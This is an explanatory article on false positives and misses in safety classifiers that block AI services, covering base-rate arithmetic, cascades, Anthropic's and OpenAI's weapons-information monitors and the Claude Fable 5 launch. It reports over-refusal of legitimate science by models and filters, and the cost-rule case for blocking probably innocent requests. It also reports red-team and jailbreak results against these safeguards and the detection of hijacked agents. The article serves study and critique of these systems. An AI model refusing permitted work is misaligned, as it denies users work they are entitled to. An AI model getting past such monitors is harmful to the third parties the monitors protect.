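# Error rates and false positives of automated classifiers that halt or restrict AI services

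## How a blocking classifier is scored, and why most of its alarms can be false

Companies that run large AI models monitor them with safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a smaller model that judges whether a request, an answer or an action falls in a prohibited class, such as help with making a biological weapon, and triggers a restriction if it does, without waiting for a person. On a large service, it makes millions of these judgments a day. It can mistakenly stop something harmless or let something harmful through. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. The two errors also affect different people, and one is far easier to count than the other.

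### What a classifier reads and what it can trigger

Most classifiers read text. An input classifier reads the user's request, an output classifier reads the answer while the main model is still writing it, and an exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system for Anthropic's Claude models that also uses activations, the large arrays of intermediate numbers a language model produces as it generates each word. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it into a probability of harm. The probe requires almost no extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations.

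Monitors for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services, check the agent's actions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested one such monitor, AlignmentCheck, in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's original request and the agent's steps so far, and has it judge whether the newest step serves a purpose the user never asked for.

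The mildest restriction is refusing a single request. A classifier that reads an answer as it is being written can cut it off partway. Some services fall back to a less capable model instead of refusing a flagged request. With agents, the service can block one action and let the rest of the task continue. Repeated flags can lead the company to suspend an account, and in the most severe cases a flag can pause a training run or take a whole service offline. Someone whose request is wrongly refused spends a minute rephrasing it, whereas a wrong suspension can leave them without their work tools for days, so an error rate means little unless one knows what restriction a flag triggers.

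### Four outcomes and one invented day

When a classifier checks a harmful item, it either flags it (a true positive) or misses it (a false negative). When the item is harmless, the classifier either flags it (a false positive) or passes it (a true negative). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful items that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Each measure is a fraction of a different total, and much of the confusion about error rates comes from mistaking one measure for another.

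A fourth quantity, the base rate, is the share of all incoming items that are harmful. It depends on the traffic, not on the classifier.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The day then comes out like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
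| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Passed | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |
| All | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Of some 10,095 alarms, 95 are true. Precision is about 0.9%, or roughly 105 false alarms for every true one, from a classifier that gives the right verdict on 99.9% of everything it reads. (A classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time, which is why accuracy is a useless score here.) With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of harmful items caught and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

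precision = *b·d* / (*b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, precision would rise only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise precision to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be true, the classifier could flag no more than about one in 105,000 harmless requests.

Stefan Axelsson brought this argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge what an alarm means from the quality of the test alone, ignoring how common the event is. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that raised a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless events would produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so about 2% of alarms would be real. Even with perfect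 detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be true. He concluded that such a system is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

He was concerned about the security officer who has to respond to the alarms. Based on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, he thought most people would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false, though he conceded that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

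The same arithmetic holds for detectors of hijacked AI agents. Abbasi and colleagues examined a detector that, given one attacked and one harmless session at random, scores the attacked one higher 88% of the time, a respectable result on a common measure. At the threshold they set, it caught 77% of attacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. In a test set split evenly between the two, about 80% of its alarms would be true. If only 2% of sessions were attacked, 7.6% of its alarms would be true, with 12.2 false alarms for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of language models as judges of hidden manipulation in other models' answers, likewise found that precision falls sharply when only 5% of the answers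 are manipulative.

The choice of harmless test items matters about as much. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% when the harmless items were all ordinary sessions, and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. A false-positive rate measured on casual conversation is therefore a poor guide to how often a virologist's harmless work will be flagged.

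A classifier with low precision can still affect the typical user very little. In the invented example, a person who sends 20 harmless requests a day is wrongly blocked about once in 50 days. But when a request is flagged, the odds are about 105 to 1 that it was harmless. A single flag may be good enough for refusing one answer, but it is very weak grounds for accusing someone.

### Two stages instead of one

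A common way to reduce false alarms is a two-stage cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes only what it flags to a slower, more accurate one. Anthropic points out, in its plain-language account of the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, that the first stage can have a high false-positive rate without frustrating users because it never refuses a request itself.

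Two classifiers run in sequence could produce the numbers in the invented example. Suppose the first stage flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. It then escalates about 500,000 requests a day, and the base rate rises from 1 in 100,000 among all requests to about 1 in 5,000 among those escalated. If the second stage flags 96% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches 95% of all harmful requests (0.99 × 0.96) and wrongly flags 0.1% of all harmless ones (0.05 × 0.02). The second classifier, which takes more compute, runs on only one request in twenty. Cunningham and colleagues report similar proportions in practice, with about 5.5% of traffic escalated and 0.05% refused.

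The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so it can't catch anything harmful that the first stage misses. Developers therefore set the first stage's threshold low. The second stage also helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. If both wrongly flag the same harmless chemistry question, the second stage doesn't prevent the false alarm.

### When it is rational to block the probably innocent

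Most classifiers give each item a score and act when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless items. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so a precision of 0.9% does not by itself show that the classifier is too strict.

Write C_fp for the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_fn for the cost of missing a harmful one, and take the two correct outcomes as costing nothing. Blocking a request costs, on average, C_fp times the probability that the request is harmless. Letting it through costs C_fn times the probability that it is harmful. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

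P(harm) > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The rule goes back to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which gives the example of a bank that sensibly declines a large credit-card payment even though the payment is "most likely legitimate". *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the compact form used here.

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. The company should then block a request with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful, even though it is 99.98% likely to be innocent. By that weighting, the classifier in the invented example looks lenient if anything, because its 10,000 false blocks do 10,000 units of harm a day, while the 95 misses it prevents would have done 950,000. Its blocking does more good than harm if a miss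 is more than about 105 times as bad as a false block, because it makes about 105 false blocks for each correct one. Some developers go further and deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests as a safety margin.

The rule can also be used to argue for switching the service off. About one in two million of the requests that the invented classifier passes is harmful, so anyone who considers one miss worse than two million false blocks has an argument for refusing those requests too. People do sometimes weigh catastrophic harms about that heavily, and the conclusion then rests almost entirely on a number that nobody has measured.

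For this rule, Ling and Sheng assume that the costs are known and are the same for every case. Elkan had already noted that costs often differ between cases, since a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of that payment. For an AI service, the costs also vary with the restriction. Switching an innocent user to a weaker model does less harm than refusing the request, which lowers C_fp and justifies a lower threshold, while suspending an account calls for a higher one. The company that sets the threshold also bears only part of either cost, because its users bear most of the cost of false blocks and a successful attack would mostly hurt third parties.

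The remaining assumption is that the probabilities are right. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the items to which it assigns a 1% chance of harm, 1% really are harmful. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the cost ratio can serve directly as the threshold only if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and numerous. Safety classifiers are seldom trained on representative data, because their training sets have to contain a far higher share of harmful requests than real traffic does. Elkan proved that when only the base rate differs, multiplying the classifier's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old corrects for the difference. For example, if a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives a score of 99%, the corrected probability is about 0.1% in traffic where 1 request in 100,000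 is harmful. Checking calibration at a threshold of 0.01% would take tens of thousands of labelled requests with scores near that level to find even a handful of harmful ones.

### Many decisions in a row

A false-positive rate applies to one decision, and people and agents make many. If each harmless decision has a probability *p* of raising a false alarm, and the decisions are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* decisions is

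1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5% over a hundred decisions and 63% over a thousand. An agent that makes 200 tool calls has an 18% chance of being wrongly blocked before it finishes. Any system that restricts a whole session because of one flagged step has this problem. AlignmentCheck works that way, and when Abbasi and colleagues ran it on an openly available Llama model, it flagged 17% of the harmless sessions in one benchmark. In sessions of ten steps, a false-positive rate of 1.9% per step would be enough to produce that result.

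False alarms can also accumulate within a single answer. A classifier that monitors an answer as it is generated scores it at every token (a word or part of one), and one flag blocks everything after it. At one false alarm per 100,000 tokens, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of being cut off. Cunningham and colleagues address this by averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that an isolated spike doesn't stop an answer. They use a 16-token window in training and a running average in use.

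False alarms are usually not independent, because their causes persist. A toxicologist uses the vocabulary of poisons every day, so a classifier that wrongly flags one of her questions will probably flag the next. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, adds that safety classifiers can reflect social biases and react too often to some kinds of content. When errors cluster like this, the formula overstates how many people get false alarms and badly understates how often those people get them. In the extreme case, a rate of 0.1% could mean that one user in a thousand has every request wrongly refused and everyone else has none refused. Developers usually publish only the average rate, which would be the same if the errors were spread evenly.

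The same formula applies to repeated attacks. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes fourteen independent attempts has a better than even chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts, like real false alarms, are not independent, but the advantage of retrying is one reason companies look beyond single requests to the account behind them.

### Where a person stands in the decision

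An obvious remedy for false alarms is to have a person check them, and there are three main ways to arrange this. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person vetoes in time. In the third design, the system halts at once, and a person decides later whether to resume. The second design has a long history in research on automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) ranks automation on a ten-level scale, and the sixth level gives the person a limited time to veto.

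Each design needs a default on timeout, meaning what happens if the person has not decided in time. People sleep, miss messages and hesitate, so the default will sometimes determine the outcome. If nobody responds, the service keeps running under a design that requires approval for a halt, but stops under one that halts unless someone objects. These two designs can otherwise be identical, with the same person, the same screen and the same ten minutes to decide.

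The right design depends on how quickly the harm could happen compared with how long a person needs to decide on a halt. Deciding takes longer than it seems to, because the person must first notice the alarm and work out what it means. If the harm would take a week and the review takes an hour, waiting for approval does no damage. If an agent can delete a database in two seconds, a person who has to approve the halt will do so after the database is gone. Nuclear engineers have written this comparison into a standard on manual actions at nuclear power plants. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, it sets time criteria for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or whether the action has to be automatic.

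The cost rule also applies to this choice. If the alarm is false, stopping first means losing the service for the length of the review. If the alarm is true, waiting carries an expected loss of C_fn multiplied by the chance that the harm is complete before the person decides. Stopping first looks best where harm is fast and a halt is easy to undo. It looks much worse where the halt itself does damage, or where false alarms are so frequent that the service is under review most of the time.

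Low precision is a problem for all three designs. At five minutes per alarm, the 10,095 alarms of the invented day would occupy about 105 reviewers full time, and each would see roughly one true alarm per shift. Axelsson expected people in that position to stop paying attention. A person on the loop also has to stay attentive for the veto window to be useful, which can be hard even when alarms are few. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its design guidance that awareness of a system's state "cannot be sustained passively", and that people with little to do may respond more slowly in an emergency.

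### Why misses are harder to count

Reviewers can find false alarms by checking what the classifier flagged, and the people affected may also complain. A sample of flagged items gives a direct estimate of precision. Misses are harder to find, because the five in the hypothetical day are among almost ten million passed requests, and someone reading those at random would go through about two million before finding one.

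This asymmetry explains why developers usually publish a good false-positive figure and a more doubtful miss rate. The refusal rate on production traffic is the share of real requests that the classifier blocks. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, this rate approximates the false-positive rate. In the example, the two are 0.101% and 0.100%. A modest sample is enough to estimate it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version of Anthropic's system, reported an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 conversations. At the example's base rate, a sample of that size would most likely contain no harmful requests.

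To estimate how often a classifier misses harmful requests, developers have to use collections of known attacks or pay people to attack the system. The result depends on who attacks and how hard they try, so Cunningham and colleagues report the number of serious flaws found per thousand attempts by their testers. This rate is useful for comparing versions of a system, but it is not an estimate of the share of real misuse that gets through, because nobody knows how closely the testers resemble real offenders.

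Classifiers are best at detecting known attacks. In the largest evaluation of intrusion detectors that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. About 25 years later, Abbasi and colleagues found that one type of detector was almost perfect when they trained and tested it on the same benchmark, but did no better than chance on that benchmark when they trained it on another.

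## Classifiers that block weapons information

Anthropic has published figures on both kinds of error for several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, its system for blocking jailbreaks of Claude models. Jailbreaks are attempts to get a forbidden answer by disguising the request or manipulating the model. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its engineers worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every question in a field, because building a weapon takes many steps, and someone who gets one good answer by luck still lacks the rest.

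### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English that sorts topics into forbidden and permitted ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their rules for chemical weapons forbade help with acquiring or producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, but permitted school chemistry, food preservation and soap making. The rules also permitted many harmful topics unrelated to chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money, because the classifier was meant to block only chemical weapons content.

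A Claude model trained without refusals then wrote requests and answers for every category. The engineers removed the cases where it had refused anyway, translated and paraphrased the rest, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They added harmless requests collected from contractors and trained two language models on all these examples, an input classifier and an output classifier. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the output classifier cut off 1.17% of the answers only after harmful details had appeared.

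Adding synthetic examples from the list of permitted topics to the training data also improved the classifiers' detection of attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry raises fewer false alarms at any given threshold, so the engineers can lower the threshold and catch more attacks without wrongly blocking more users.

### Which 2025 figure belongs to which system

Anthropic first offered outsiders rewards of up to $15,000 to get past a prototype classifier and obtain answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of them found a universal jailbreak, and the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.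 Refusing that much made it hard to get past, but also made it unusable in a commercial service.

The improved version used smaller classifier models, more training data and recalibrated thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, and the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Running them increased compute use by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. That rise amounts to 19 extra refusals, which, treated as a simple count, is consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 0.6%.

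When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider CBRN rules, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the 0.38 points for rules covering only one class of weapon.

The classifiers affected chemists more than the average user. Claude itself refused 3.6% of 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam benchmark and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the limited knowledge of a small classifier, since larger ones made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness. The share of harmless items the system blocks ranges from less than 0.5% to about 26%, depending on the measure.

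Determined people could evidently still get past the classifiers, even though only 4.4% of machine-written prompts did. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration, again limited to chemical weapons, and 339 people who cleared at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

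### The 2026 system, step by step

Further testing of the 2025 design revealed attacks in which neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system in stages and paid testers to attack each stage.

The first change replaced the separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. Testers then found about half as many serious flaws per attempt. Compute use rose by 50% because a larger model had to read every answer.

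A classifier about a third the size of the main one screened all traffic first and passed on only the roughly 10% that it flagged. Together with newer models and software improvements, this cut computation by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation because it had to process all the traffic.

The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe also makes different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. A second stage can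 correct the first only if their mistakes differ. Used alone, however, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic takes this route. The system then combines the two scores:

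final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, so a score of zero means an even chance of harm. If the probe's score is +2 (an 88% chance of harm) and the second classifier's is −3 (a 5% chance), the combined score is −0.25, or about 44%. The second classifier can therefore lower a suspicious score substantially, but the probe's score still affects the result. At the thresholds Cunningham and colleagues chose, the system refused 0.05% of traffic, or about one in every 110 exchanges that the probe escalated.

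The table compares the versions. In its last four rows, compute is relative to the earlier design, and a serious failure is an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Refusals on real traffic | Compute for the classifiers | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, CBRN rules | about 44% | – | no universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours |
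| 2025 improved version, chemical rules | +0.38 points | 23.7% of the model's own | 4.4% of machine-written attacks succeeded |
| 2025 improved version, CBRN rules | about 1.74% | – | fewer than the prototype on replayed attacks |
| Earlier design, rebuilt for comparison | 0.073% | 100 | 0.0187 per 1,000 attempts (13 in 695,000) |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 0.0089 per 1,000 (2 in 226,000) |
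| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 | 0.0088 per 1,000 (5 in 569,000) |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.0051 per 1,000 (1 in 198,000) |

The final system refuses about 40% more traffic than the two-stage cascade did. Its clearest gain is in compute. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious flaw, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. This is the lowest failure rate in the table, but it is based on a single flaw. If the final system were as vulnerable as the earlier design, testers would still have found one flaw or none in about 12% of campaigns this size. For the later campaigns, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward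 to $35,000. These changes probably made the testers more effective, in which case the table understates the improvement.

The paid programme's results don't set an upper limit on what attackers can do. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Two refusal rates for the earlier design

Cunningham and colleagues give two refusal rates for the earlier generation of classifiers: 0.38%, cited from the 2025 paper, and 0.073%, from their own comparison. They measured the second rate on their own rebuilt version during its first week on real traffic. Neither paper reconciles the two figures, but differences in method explain much of the difference between them.

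The biggest difference is probably the threshold. In 2025 the engineers looked for the best detection that added no more than 0.5 percentage points of false positives on long WildChat conversations, and they allowed up to 5% on single questions. For the rebuilt version, they set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. This much stricter limit on false positives more than offset the wider CBRN rules, which should have increased refusals.

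The two papers also use different units, as the 2025 figure is a share of conversations and the 2026 figure is a share of queries. If each conversation contained five queries and errors were independent, an error rate of 0.073% of queries would affect 0.36% of conversations. Neither paper gives the average length of a conversation, and errors cluster, so this calculation shows only that the choice of unit could make a large difference. The classifier models and the Claude models they guarded also changed between the papers.

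The size of the new system's improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. Compared with the rebuilt version, which its engineers measured in the same units, the rate fell about 32%, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

### What a 0.05% refusal rate means

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the classifier scored real traffic without acting on it. At that rate, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once every 100 days, compared with about once every 13 days at a rate of 0.38%.

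Anthropic's public summary describes the 0.05% figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues define it more cautiously, as the share of all production queries that the system would have refused, and they don't break those queries down into harmful and harmless. Some of the refusals may have been correct, so 0.05% is close to a ceiling on the false-positive rate.

How many depends on the base rate. Take the service from the earlier example, with 10 million requests a day of which 100 are harmful, and assume that the classifier catches 95 of them. At a refusal rate of 0.38% it would refuse 38,000 requests, and precision would be 0.25%, with about 400 false alarms for every true one. At 0.05% it would refuse 5,000, and precision would be 1.9%, with about 52 false alarms for every true one. If harmful requests were ten times as common, precision at 0.05% would rise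 to 19%. Cutting the refusal rate made a flag much better evidence than before, but on either assumption most flagged users have done nothing wrong. (The 95% is borrowed from the machine-written attacks of 2025. The share of real misuse that the classifier catches is unknown.)

The average also doesn't show who gets blocked. A shadow deployment can't measure how people respond to a refusal, and someone who rephrases a blocked question five times may be blocked five more times. The 2025 tests on chemistry suggest that wrongful refusals fall heavily on a few professions, but Cunningham and colleagues publish no figures by field for the final system. The rate also excludes refusals that come from Claude's own training.

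### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI built a similar cascade for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code for the user, but published different numbers about it. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast first classifier that determines only whether content concerns biology. Content that concerns biology goes to a second monitor, a reasoning model that classifies it under a list of biological threats, if any apply, and determines whether the user may see it. Both tiers cover all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

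OpenAI reports recall, the share of target items that a classifier catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that are actually targets. On a sample that imitates real traffic, the first tier, which looks for biology, had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. A false alarm at this stage only sends a conversation about another subject to a second check. A miss matters more, because the second tier never checks the 4% of biology conversations that the first tier misses.

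The second tier had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI measured these on deliberately difficult items, including successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk research. Biology specialists labelled every item. The second tier's recall is presumably higher than 83.8% on ordinary dangerous requests. The two tiers' test sets have little in common, so the product of their recalls, 80%, is not a reliable estimate of how much dangerous content the cascade catches.

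The precision figure doesn't carry over to real use either, because it depends on the share of test items that were dangerous. If half were, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. OpenAI chose the items because they were hard to tell apart, so that rate is less alarming than it would be on everyday biology. OpenAI gives no refusal rate for the monitors on real traffic, so nobody can compare them with Anthropic's 0.05%.

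The two companies' first stages also sort traffic differently. Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm, so a biologist's routine question may pass without further checks. OpenAI's first tier is meant to send nearly everything a biologist asks to the second monitor, so whether she is wrongly blocked depends almost entirely on that monitor. OpenAI tuned both tiers to catch as much as possible and accepted that they would "sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses". During testing, 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent in 179 submissions, of which 25 were complaints that the agent had been too cautious about safe biology. These complaints don't establish an error rate, but they do show that specialists ran into the problem quickly.

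These figures date from July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) described that model's safeguards as broadly similar to those of earlier models in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI has also tried to rely less on a yes-or-no verdict. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI argues that a choice between refusing and complying works poorly for biology, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous, and it trained the model to give the safe part of an answer. For scientists who need the details, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) presents a biology model that only qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners can use. Vetting users makes any given alarm more likely to be false, which is a reason to set a higher alarm threshold for vetted users.

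### Outside tests on harmless prompts

Outsiders can't sample a company's traffic, so they write or collect harmless prompts and count the refusals. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), 14 specialists wrote 61 routine life-science tasks and 46 tasks that imitate threats. When the routine tasks were put as plain requests, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%, depending on the model and the software around it. Rates for the imitation threats ranged from 1% to 62%, and models tended to refuse the legitimate research more often. In most configurations the provider's safety filter blocked more requests than the model declined, so the benchmark partly tests deployed classifiers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* explains the results by arguing that refusals follow the surface wording of a request.

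The outside test's range of 7% to 74% and the developer's average of 0.05% can both be correct. If requests like those in the test made up one in a thousand real requests, a filter that refused half of them and nothing else would have an overall refusal rate of 0.05%. A filter with that average could still be close to unusable for some laboratories. The outside test covers only 61 tasks and doesn't measure how often people send similar requests.

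*RefusalBench* (2026) put 141 biology research prompts to 19 models and counted blocks by the provider's filter as refusals. Because a model that refused nothing would score perfectly on harmless prompts, the benchmark includes a separate control of 15 prompts with no defensive or medical purpose, which a well-behaved model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

Researchers have more freedom with guard models, safety classifiers that anyone can download. The table compares some of their results with the developers' own.

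| Classifier | Harmless items | Wrongly flagged | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 system | all real traffic | at most about 0.05% | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Anthropic, 2025 chemical version | chemistry queries | 3.4% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Anthropic, 2025 chemical version | very hard chemistry questions | 26.05% | Sharma and colleagues |
| LlamaGuard | writing, reasoning and general knowledge | about 2% | *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* |
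| WildGuard | prompts with three suspicious-looking words or phrases | 2.65% | *Safety Reconstructed* |
| Qwen3Guard | the same | 3.54% | *Safety Reconstructed* |
| Granite | the same | 10.62% | *Safety Reconstructed* |
| SelfDefend, direct version | harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals | 21.60% | *SelfGrader* |

Most of the open guard models cover hate speech, violence and crime as well as weapons, a much wider range than Anthropic's classifier covers, so they have more chances to raise a false alarm. Their false positive rates also rise when harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite's rate rose from 1.77% for prompts with one trigger to 10.62% for prompts with three. Each group had only about 113 prompts, so the higher figure represents 12 mistakes.

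Whether a guard model appears prone to false positives can depend on the prompts used to test it. ShieldGemma, a family of guard models from Google, flagged none of the harmless prompts in *Safety Reconstructed*. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, found the same family far more prone to false alarms than to misses at every point it tested, and describes this as severe over-refusal. Some detectors also flag material unrelated to anything dangerous. When *SelfGrader* (2026) combined its own detector with SelfDefend's model, the pair flagged 96.34% of the prompts in a standard set of programming exercises.

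Many of these measurements come from outside researchers promoting a rival product, who have as much reason as developers to choose a flattering test. *SelfGrader* reports no false positives for its own detector in the tests where others did worst, as does *Safety Reconstructed* for its own guard model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that its safeguard tied with LlamaGuard for the best result. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a 4.80% false positive rate for its guard on harmless prompts that contain words such as "kill", in the sense of ending a computer process.

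Commercial services are even harder to compare. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guard models, including services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and found that many of the commercial ones return only a verdict, without the score behind it. Without the score, researchers can't adjust the threshold for flagging a prompt, so when a service flags many harmless prompts, they can't tell whether the classifier is weak or its threshold is set cautiously.

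## The launch, suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that covered far more ordinary work than its earlier weapons filters. The underlying model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic supplies the same model, with fewer restrictions, to a small group of security specialists under the name Claude Mythos 5. The public version has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's answers on a large scale to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

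Over the next three weeks Anthropic apologised for one safeguard, took the model offline for everyone in response to a government order, and brought it back with a stricter classifier.

### A wider safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers blocked questions on almost all of biology, whereas Anthropic's earlier ones had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic explained in its launch post that well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research, and that its models could now do real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

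Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places cybersecurity requests on a spectrum from clearly benign to clearly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). Ambiguous requests fall in between, such as finding vulnerabilities, which defenders and attackers both do. The classifiers block everything harmful or ambiguous, plus a safety margin of requests that are probably benign. Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any earlier Anthropic launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

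The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores as only slightly suspicious. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because someone who slightly fools the classifier reaches only material in the margin, which is very unlikely to be harmful. Early evidence on protection was good, though testing had been short. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

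Anthropic defended blocking so much by arguing that refining the classifiers first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. With the fallback, a biologist still got the answer Opus 4.8 would have given before the launch, while people in other fields got the new model. The cost rule implies that a low threshold is justified when a false block does little harm. The argument is weaker for software developers who use the model through its programming interface (API), where, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a flag led to an outright refusal unless the developer had switched on the fallback.

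### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can be a short chat or a long coding job, so this figure can't be compared directly with a rate per request. If the rate is exactly 5% and flags are independent, about 0.5% of requests trigger a fallback in sessions of ten requests, and about 0.1% do in sessions of 50. Under the same assumptions, someone who opens 20 sessions a month has a 64% chance of seeing at least one fallback that month. If flags are concentrated among a few users, the chance is lower for most people.

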